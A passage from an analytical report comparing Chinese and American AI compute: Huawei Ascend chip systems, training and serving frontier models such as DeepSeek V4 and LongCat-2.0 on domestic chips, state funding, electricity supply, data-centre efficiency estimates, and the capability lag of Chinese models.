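Until then, SMIC can expand with DUV. In 2025, ASML could still legally sell China a DUV machine good enough for 7 nm chips, and SMIC had stockpiled other tools before controls took effect. Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue. He wants Washington to restrict SMEE, China's leading lithography company, and to press Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China tools that American companies can't. If they agree, China's expansion will slow well before its own machines are ready.

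### The case for faster progress

Huawei is more optimistic than the American analysts. David Wang, its rotating chairman, promises a new Ascend generation every year and says that speed will keep doubling. Huawei's method, which it calls Tau Scaling, is to reduce the time a whole system spends moving and processing data, partly by linking thousands of chips, instead of relying on smaller transistors. The early 960DT gives Wang's promise some credibility, if Huawei delivers it on time. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications expert, told the Global Times that China has begun to catch up with world standards in most areas of chipmaking and that its momentum is "unstoppable". MetaX, for example, says that its C600 is made entirely with domestic processes and entered mass production in May 2026.

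The most important evidence for faster growth comes from SemiAnalysis, which supports export controls. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It is building its own factories, and some reports suggested that together they could produce more than SMIC in 2026. If they succeed, estimates of processor die production based on SMIC alone will be much too low. SemiAnalysis calculated that China's advanced factories could have supplied dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if there had been enough HBM. That would have been about 3.9 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

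A sudden improvement in CXMT's yields, or a US decision to allow HBM sales, could raise Chinese output faster than most of these forecasts suggest, but neither had happened by early December 2026. Huawei acknowledged in September that it still couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware.

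## Can frontier models be trained and served on Chinese chips?

Chinese chips can already run very large models for users, but it takes roughly three to five Huawei chips to replace one current Nvidia chip. They can also train large models, though the ratio for training is closer to eight or ten to one, and no outsider has confirmed that a developer has trained a leading model on them from scratch. Supporters of Huawei's approach argue that many weaker chips, well connected, can do the work of fewer strong ones, which is partly true, and more so for running models than for training them.

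### How Huawei connects its chips

In every large AI system, the group of chips that share the fastest links is called the scale-up domain. Nvidia's current domain is one rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses thousands of optical modules to join 384 Ascend 910C chips. It takes up 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for network equipment. Huawei has also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, for the last quarter of 2026.

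The table uses figures from Liao, in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, and from Epoch AI. The SuperPoD's 16-bit speed is half its announced 8-bit speed.

| | Nvidia GB200 rack | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Speed at 16 bits (petaflops) | 180 | 300 | about 4,000 |
| High-bandwidth or similar memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 1,152 TB |
| Link speed per chip | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
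| Can all chips send at full speed at once? | Yes | Yes | No |

CloudMatrix has just over five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, 1.7 times the arithmetic speed and 3.6 times the memory. This comparison favours Huawei because it sets 16 racks against one. Five Nvidia racks would have 360 chips and three times CloudMatrix's arithmetic speed. But data would move between those racks at only 100 GB/s per chip, while any CloudMatrix chip can send data to any other at 400 GB/s. Huawei's advantage is therefore the number of chips it can link at high speed. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as the single Nvidia rack.

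The figures of 72 and 384 describe the same kind of network. Engineers call it non-blocking, which means that every chip can send data at full speed at the same time without causing congestion. Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD has a hierarchy:

1. 64 chips share a rack.
2. 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight pods.

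Each chip in Huawei's SuperPoD can send data into the network at 1,000 GB/s, but Huawei doesn't guarantee that the data will reach a distant chip at that rate. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that other traffic may be using. Huawei also doesn't publish the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data per second half the chips can send to the other half. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how well 8,192 chips would work together on one task.

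A hierarchy isn't necessarily a bad design. Google links 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system, and communication speed there also depends on where the chips sit. Nvidia could build something similar, but 72 of its chips are powerful enough to handle most of the work that needs constant communication. A larger system also has more switches and optical modules that can fail. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip rack, and Huawei's SuperPoD has more than 100 times as many chips.

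### Which workloads suit a large group of chips

Large groups of chips work best for mixture-of-experts models, which most leading Chinese developers now build. These models contain hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A company can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds fewer experts and spends less time reading parameters from memory. The chips then have to exchange many small messages for every token, which is easier over a large, fast network.

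*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper for DeepSeek's current model family, gives a way to calculate how fast the links must be. For each byte that a chip exchanges with other chips, the experts in the larger V4 model need 6,144 arithmetic operations. If a chip takes longer to do those operations than to exchange the byte, it can do both at once and lose no time waiting. The bandwidth it needs is therefore:

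bandwidth = chip's speed ÷ 6,144

| Chip | Speed at 8 bits (petaflops) | Bandwidth needed | Bandwidth available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 1.5 | 245 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT in the SuperPoD | 1.0 | 163 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s into the network |
| Nvidia GB200 within a rack | 5.0 | 814 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 between racks | 5.0 | 814 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

Slower chips need less bandwidth because they take longer to do each calculation. By this measure, a connection across the SuperPoD could fall to about a sixth of its nominal speed before it slowed the chips down. Nvidia's chips have enough bandwidth inside the rack but far too little outside it.

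This supports Huawei's approach for one important kind of work. But the formula covers only the traffic between experts and assumes data arrives without delay. It also shows only whether the links keep the chips waiting, so a system with fast enough links could still be slow because of its chips.

Liao makes the strongest case for Huawei's strategy. He concedes that its systems are less energy-efficient, more complex and unproven for frontier training, but argues that Huawei's aim is "an AI system that China can obtain, deploy, and iterate". By that standard, CloudMatrix has already succeeded. Helping China match the leading Western laboratories is harder, because their suppliers are also building larger systems. Nvidia plans domains of 576 chips for 2028, with each chip far more powerful than Huawei's.

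### CANN and CUDA

Developers program AI chips through layers of software. Nvidia's platform is CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared in 2018 and includes a compiler, a library of common calculations and HCCL, which manages communication between chips. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and a Huawei add-on translates PyTorch's instructions into CANN's.

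The translation often takes time and reduces performance. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It is a separate body of code that replaces large parts of the original. Its features only partly match those available on Nvidia chips, and the match varies between releases. A company that adopts a new model may therefore find that a feature it relies on is missing or behaves differently on Ascend.

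To close the gap with Nvidia, Huawei has released much of CANN as open source and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch, vLLM and other common tools. Earlier Ascend chips used a programming method that was hard to learn and incompatible with code for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the method CUDA uses, even though this takes up space on a smaller processor.

Chinese developers' use of the chips may help more than any of these. Much of CUDA's quality comes from years of work with leading AI companies, whose demanding use of the chips exposes faults that Nvidia then fixes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit from the same process, because Chinese developers are short of chips and have a strong reason to get the most out of each Ascend. They also publish more about their models than most Western companies, so Huawei can learn earlier what its next chips will need to do.

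DeepSeek's V4 paper shows this process at an early stage. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and reports that the method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. It also advises chip designers on bandwidth, power and communication. But the code DeepSeek released for this method is for CUDA, so developers outside the company got the benefit on Nvidia hardware first. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's CANN years behind CUDA.

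### Serving models

The most detailed measurements of inference come from Huawei itself. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on the 384-chip system. They separated prefill from decode and placed one expert on each processor die. Each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill and 1,943 in decode, with users waiting less than 50 milliseconds for each new token.

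Zuo and colleagues say this beats published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 in output per unit of rated speed. They are claiming that Huawei's system wastes less of its capacity, not that one Ascend chip does more work than one H100. The Nvidia chips in the comparison were also a generation old by 2025. When the researchers cut the waiting time to 15 milliseconds, decode throughput fell by 72%, to 538 tokens a second per chip. Faster replies reduce output on any hardware, but the loss is a bigger problem for a country short of chips.

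DeepSeek V4 is the most important commercial case. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support it. DeepSeek therefore probably serves V4 partly on Huawei chips, but these statements don't show how much of its traffic runs on them.

More specific figures come only from a leak. In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and a supposed transcript spread online. According to Tech Buzz China, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. Bloomberg's report suggests that a leak occurred, but it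 doesn't confirm the transcript's wording or numbers.

Tech Buzz China calculated whether such a fleet could handle DeepSeek's paid traffic. It estimated from DeepSeek's prices and estimated revenue that the paid services process 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running V4 Pro, the larger model, or 11 trillion to 17 trillion running mostly the smaller V4 Flash. If Flash handled 70% of all tokens, as Tech Buzz China estimates it does for requests from AI agents, the fleet could process about 6 trillion to 10 trillion a day. That would probably cover the paid traffic, but with little to spare if demand is near 10 trillion, and the demand estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chatbot.

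Liang's ratio of four to one is also plausible for inference. In Tech Buzz China's model, one Nvidia GB300 does about as much inference as three Ascend 950DTs, and a rougher comparison with test results gives a ratio of three to five. The GB300 has five times the arithmetic speed but only twice the memory and memory bandwidth, and decode depends mostly on memory.

For inference, the claim that many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones is largely correct, because a company can add capacity by running more copies of a model on more systems. The supply of chips limits Chinese companies, and serving more users leaves fewer chips for training.

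### Training models

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and skills with much less data. Reports that a company "trained" a model on Chinese chips often don't specify the stage, even though the difference is important.

Post-training is easier to move to Huawei's chips than pre-training is. In reinforcement learning, one of the main post-training methods, the model generates many possible answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing is inference, used to generate the answers. But some post-training changes all of a model's parameters and, like pre-training, requires the chips to synchronise constantly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this kind of post-training for the DeepSeek V4 models on a Huawei Ascend system, so researchers have attempted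 at least part of the harder work.

In the best-known attempt at pre-training on Chinese chips, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. Epoch AI recounts that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The account is second-hand, and outsiders have no training records to check it against. Epoch AI uses it as an example of CANN's weakness, but unreliable chips or links between them could also have caused the failure. The attempt also predates much of Huawei's recent work on software, so it is better evidence about Ascend in 2025 than about Ascend today.

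#### DeepSeek V4

Press reports disagree about whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips. Reuters, as relayed by Tech Buzz China, reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that V4 Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference.

Both reports could be broadly right. Shen was contrasting inference with pre-training and may not have considered post-training, where Ascend chips would have been most useful. Huawei's statement didn't specify a stage. DeepSeek's tests show that its engineers can run important parts of the model on Ascend chips, but not that they pre-trained it on them. On present evidence, V4 is a good example of Chinese chips being used for inference and possibly for post-training, but not for pre-training.

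#### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The strongest evidence that frontier models can be pre-trained on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The model description, *LongCat-2.0*, says Meituan trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of specialised AI chips. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan says no error forced it to return to an earlier version of the model.

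The description names neither the chipmaker nor the number of chips. *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, attributes the figure of 50,000 Chinese chips to Meituan's launch statement. But *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, says the company never officially gave a total. Several news outlets took the number from the announcement, so Meituan probably stated it at launch and left it out of the later description.

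The supplier was almost certainly Huawei, because Meituan said it used HCCL, Huawei's communication software. The chips were probably an older model, because Meituan said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, so they couldn't have been Huawei's 910C or 950. Tech Buzz China concludes that they were most likely Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 GB each, or something similar.

Meituan's numbers also fit together. A standard approximation for the arithmetic in pre-training is six operations per active parameter per token:

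6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 910B chips would need about 33 days to train LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens. It assumes the chips reach 30% of their rated speed, the share Huawei reported for its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends, and it allows for time lost to failures. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At 1 trillion a day, the training would take 35 days, close to Tech Buzz China's estimate.

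The daily figure also gives a rough estimate of how much computing power 50,000 older Chinese chips provide. Processing one trillion tokens a day requires about 3.3 exaflops of useful arithmetic, which about 11,000 H100s could supply if they also reached 30% of their rated speed. Meituan claims more than 1 trillion tokens a day, so its cluster may have done somewhat better, but it was still far less powerful than the number of chips suggests.

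Outsiders can test how well LongCat-2.0 works, but its parameters don't show which chips it was trained on. Meituan had not yet released the parameters when it announced the model, and The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that this made verification difficult. Anyone can now download them, and third-party tests place LongCat well below the leading models.

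Meituan's claim is probably true, since the arithmetic is consistent, the software points to Huawei, and the model exists. The training's efficiency is much less certain. 杨 reports that Meituan cut the failure rate by more than 70% and raised chip utilisation 1.5-fold, but gives no baseline for either figure. Nobody can tell how much time the company lost without knowing the failure rate and the full duration of the run.

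#### Zhipu and GLM-Image

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator far smaller than LongCat, entirely on Huawei hardware. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that Huawei's chips can pre-train a frontier language model.

### How large a model could Huawei's chips train?

Huawei's chips are at a greater disadvantage in training than in inference, because the GB300's fivefold lead in arithmetic speed matters more and one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Taking both into account, Tech Buzz China estimates that one GB300 matches eight to ten Ascends for frontier training. The estimate comes from a model with assumed failure rates, because no one has published a direct test.

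Tech Buzz China then asked what it would take to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model from Moonshot. It estimated that K3's pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as LongCat's. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Tech Buzz China assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat.

| Ascend 950DTs | Estimated time for a K3-sized run |
|---|---|
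| 27,000 | 90 days |
| 50,000 | 49 days |
| 81,000 | 30 days |

The middle estimate could range from 33 to 146 days, depending on how often the cluster fails and how much of their rated speed the chips reach. The same number of GB300s might finish in five days.

The final training run may also be a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires, since developers first test many designs on smaller models. Tech Buzz China therefore thinks a K3-scale programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Huawei could supply that many, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 320,000 950DTs, and one such programme would use about a sixth to a third of them.

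Larger models would be much harder to train. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training, would use about four times as much compute as K3's. At the same efficiency, it would take 50,000 950DTs about 200 days. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time only if the larger cluster were equally reliable, and nobody has publicly shown that an Ascend cluster of that size would be.

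Adding chips from other Chinese designers wouldn't help much with the main pre-training run. Cambricon, Biren and others use different software, interconnects and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one large model across several brands of chip. Their chips can still handle experiments and inference, which would free a uniform Ascend cluster for pre-training.

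Chinese developers' choices suggest they see the same limits. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Some of this may be habit, since their code already works on CUDA. But a failed run can set a developer back by months, which is a good reason to avoid Ascend while Nvidia chips are available.

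## Can state money and cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips, and state money helps pay for data centres, power lines and chip factories. Neither gives Chinese companies many more chips in the short run, and chips are what they lack most. China's lead in electricity could matter much more around 2030 if its chipmakers greatly increase their output.

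### What the state pays for

In 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Compute", a programme to build data centres in western regions, where electricity is cheaper than in the eastern cities. Hanso (2025), writing for an Estonian defence think tank, gives the 2025 target as 300 exaflops of national computing capacity at 32-bit precision. The programme also covers computing for purposes other than AI. In 2023 China had 633 large data centres but only 60 centres for "intelligent computing". Inner Mongolia, one of the main western destinations, has since signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

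A newer and much larger plan became known in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* says Beijing is drafting a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national grid of AI data centres, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology.

China's five-year plan works out to about $59 billion a year, which is less impressive beside American private spending. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that a single American site, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, will have cost $58 billion by early 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that the three largest American AI data centres had cost about $106 billion by November 2026, more than a third of the plan's five-year total. Chinese companies also spend their own money on data centres, so the country's total spending is higher than the plan.

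The state supports chipmaking separately. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). This money addresses the real shortage, which is in chips, but progress is slow because new factories take years to build and China cannot legally buy EUV machines at any price.

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also reportedly subsidise up to half the electricity bill of large data centres that use domestic chips, as Tao describes. The subsidy is small compared with the cost of building a data centre. A site that draws 170 megawatts (MW) all year uses about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill would save about $75 million a year. Huawei's site of that size at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost an estimated $6.4 billion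 to build, so the annual saving would be a little over 1% of that.

By November 2025 the government had gone from encouraging domestic chips to requiring data centres that receive state support to use only Chinese chips. Some unfinished projects have to replace the foreign chips they planned to use. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* traces the requirement to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources.

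The rule guarantees customers for Chinese chip designers, which should make investors more willing to finance them. It helps less in 2026 because Huawei already can't meet demand, and it leaves some data centres with weaker chips than they could otherwise have had. Developers also lose time adapting models to domestic chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a Chinese AI conference, describes the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but counts this engineering work among the shortage's burdens.

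### Idle and badly sited capacity

The central government encourages local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres. Some unused capacity is therefore deliberate. It can be empty racks or idle chips.

There is some evidence of empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around Huawei's site. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the racks there are waiting for equipment or customers.

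Idle chips are harder to measure. ChinaTalk's workload estimate assumed 20% utilisation rather than measuring it. Some idleness is also normal everywhere. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of maintenance and gaps between jobs.

Many of the western sites have the wrong equipment for AI because, as Tao notes, they still concentrate on general-purpose computing and storage. Their distance from users is a smaller problem. Light travels 2,000 km through optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to write an answer. DeepSeek evidently considers the distance acceptable, since it plans to serve users from a new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

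One response to idle capacity is to connect the sites so that a customer in one city can use unused chips in another. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a company that sells data-centre services, describes a network that China switched on in December 2025. The network links 40 cities with about 55,000 km of fibre and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre.

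That claim is hard to believe for a large training run, because 10 milliseconds is a very long delay between chips. The network could more plausibly send separate jobs to whichever centre has room, but each brand of chip still needs its own software. In July 2026, Zhipu tried to reduce this problem by buying XCore Sigma, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose software runs models on several brands of chip.

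Better use of existing chips is probably the cheapest way for the state to get more compute. If chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, as ChinaTalk also assumes, raising that to 80% would provide about 45% more inference from the same chips. But that gain is small compared with Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in output.

### The electricity argument

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States. It added more than three times France's total generating capacity that year, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). According to Heffernan, China added more than eight times as much capacity as the United States. From 2026 to 2030, China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts (GW), more than the European Union's entire installed capacity,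 with two-thirds of the growth coming from renewables.

American companies have much more trouble getting power than Chinese companies do. The International Energy Agency estimates that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for essential grid equipment have doubled in three years. The United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports some of them from China. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 GW short of the power they need by 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that power also costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has invested in generation and transmission.

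OpenAI calls this difference the "electron gap" and warns that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while the gap persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy "in all forms". OpenAI and Musk have a reason to stress the danger, because both want faster approval for power projects that their own data centres need, but the delays are real.

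An American developer can get power quickly by installing gas turbines, as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has done, but this carries legal risk. The company began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site could draw 946 MW. It installed the turbines across the state border in Mississippi, where Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from May 2026. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines had no permits. The company answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. If a court ordered the turbines shut down, a large amount of American compute could go offline, at least for a time.

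Electricity gives China more room to expand, but only if Chinese companies have enough chips to use the power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners layer by layer. It puts China ahead in energy but rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

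Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test because it has everything the argument requires: cheap power, state backing and China's leading chip designer as its owner. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its compute from satellite images and public records. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* outlines their method:

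1. They counted and measured the cooling equipment on each building, which shows how much heat it can remove.
2. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the electricity.
3. They estimated which chips the buildings hold from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation.
4. They compared the result with the site's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

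In early November 2026, three of the campus's AI buildings were operating, with roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI puts their combined compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents, running on 170 MW of IT power (electricity for the computers, excluding cooling). Colossus 2 was still at 946 MW on the same date, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's figure for its compute at the beginning of that month was about 1.11 million H100 equivalents, according to a Russian news report, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

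Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 476 H100e per MW

Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 ≈ 1,175 H100e per MW

Horinger had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 and 18% of its power, or about 40% as much compute per megawatt. A local subsidy that halves the electricity price doesn't fully cancel this disadvantage, because Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic.

Other large Chinese sites are similar. The table adds a site that ByteDance may own and use, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and two more from the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two columns.

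| Site, around 1 November 2026 | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,175 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | 407 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 | 269 |

Together the four Chinese sites had three-quarters of the power of Colossus 2 but just over a quarter of its compute. Wuhu ranks lowest partly because Epoch AI thinks it holds about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, and their H100-equivalent figure understates how good they are at inference.

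The power estimates are more reliable than the compute estimates. Epoch AI says its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Satellites can photograph a site's cooling fans but not its chips, and on 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate of Wuhu's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e while hardly changing its power estimate. Horinger's figure of 476 H100e per MW also depends largely on the published specifications of the chips Epoch AI believes are there. It is a reasonable estimate of the chips' efficiency, but nobody has measured it at the site.

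Horinger was slow to build despite being near abundant power. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and needed nearly three years to reach 170 MW. SpaceXAI reached 946 MW in 16 months, although it had an existing building next door. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW. By that estimate, Horinger has about 5.5% as much compute as Colossus 2.

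Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028. Most of the extra compute will come from a building with Ascend 950DTs, which will provide only about 274 H100e per MW. That number understates the 950DT's value for inference, but Horinger would still have less than 8% of the compute that Epoch AI projected in August for Colossus 2 in early 2027.

Horinger's estimated cost is about $79,000 per H100e, compared with $32,000 for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $38 million per MW at both sites, which suggests that it assumed the same cost per MW in both countries. Real costs in China may be lower. At Horinger's estimated cost, the whole 2 trillion yuan would buy about 3.7 million H100e. Huawei would need more than four years at its 2026 production rate to make that many chips, even if it sold to no one else.

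### Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gigawatt sites

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had finished building a 1 GW data centre that used only Chinese chips. The next day, Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, also described the centre as complete and reported that Zhipu had not immediately responded to questions. A centre running at 1 GW would have been one of the two largest in the world.

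Bloomberg's own claim was narrower. According to Tom's Hardware, one unnamed person told Bloomberg that Zhipu had switched on part of the site, but didn't give its location, cost or chip supplier. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* also relays that the centre had started "partially operating". TechNode (2026) calls it "1GW-class". One gigawatt is therefore the site's design capacity, and its operating capacity is unknown.

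Huawei, the likely supplier, couldn't have provided enough chips to use a gigawatt by July. At Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW of IT power would run about 476,000 H100e, or about 340,000 if the gigawatt also has to power the cooling. Those amounts are 54% and 39% of everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Zhipu is a much smaller company than Alibaba or ByteDance. Bloomberg's source also said that Zhipu had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips. At Horinger's average, 10,000 chips draw about 15 MW, so even several such clusters would use only a small part of a gigawatt.

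DeepSeek's plans show the same mismatch between power and chips. It is building a data centre of about 1 GW at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce. That many chips would equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger. They would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 but use only about 290 MW, less than a third of the site's planned power.

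### When would more electricity help?

A data centre's compute depends on whichever runs out first:

compute in use = the smaller of (chips installed) and (power × H100e per MW)

More electricity adds compute only when a company has more chips than it can power. With chips as efficient as Horinger's, 1,000 MW can run 476,000 H100e. A Chinese company with that much power but only 200,000 H100e would use 420 MW, so another power station would not add any compute. If it had 1 million H100e, doubling its electricity would double its compute. In that case, cheap power lets it keep using old or inefficient chips that an American company might replace.

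China has more than enough power for Huawei's chips. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 GW, or 3.2 GW at the 950DT's lower efficiency. China plans to add an average of 300 GW of capacity a year, so Huawei's output would use about 1% of one year's addition. Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest, but he also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. That estimate suggests that chips are the tighter limit, at least for now.

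The United States is closer to the second position. Running all the chips Nvidia produces in 2026 would take nearly 20 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or about 4% of US electricity generation. If power shortages left half of those chips unused, the other half would still provide about 13 times as much compute as Huawei's entire output. Power shortages could slow the gap's growth, but they would have to be extreme to close it in the next year or two.

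The argument that cheap electricity can make up for weaker chips would be much stronger if China had plenty of chips. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States and gets about 40% as much compute from each megawatt. If both countries used the same share of their electricity for AI, they would have almost equal compute (2.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1). This is only an illustration, since Nvidia's next chips will also be more efficient.

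China could approach that position around 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100e that year. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 25 to 38 GW, which China could probably supply much more easily than the United States. But China would first have to make the extra memory and processor dies, and more electricity would do little to speed that up.

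## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the gap does compute explain?

The best Chinese models are probably six to eight months behind the best American ones, although published estimates range from four to ten months. That is a short lag for a country with about a seventh of America's AI compute. Chinese developers save compute by following methods others have already tested, and they have designed unusually efficient models. They also use many foreign chips, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of copying from American models. Nobody has been able to measure how much each factor narrows the gap.

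### Measuring the lag

Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI measures China's lag on any given day as the time since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14, with the peak in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that took the lead in those years was American.

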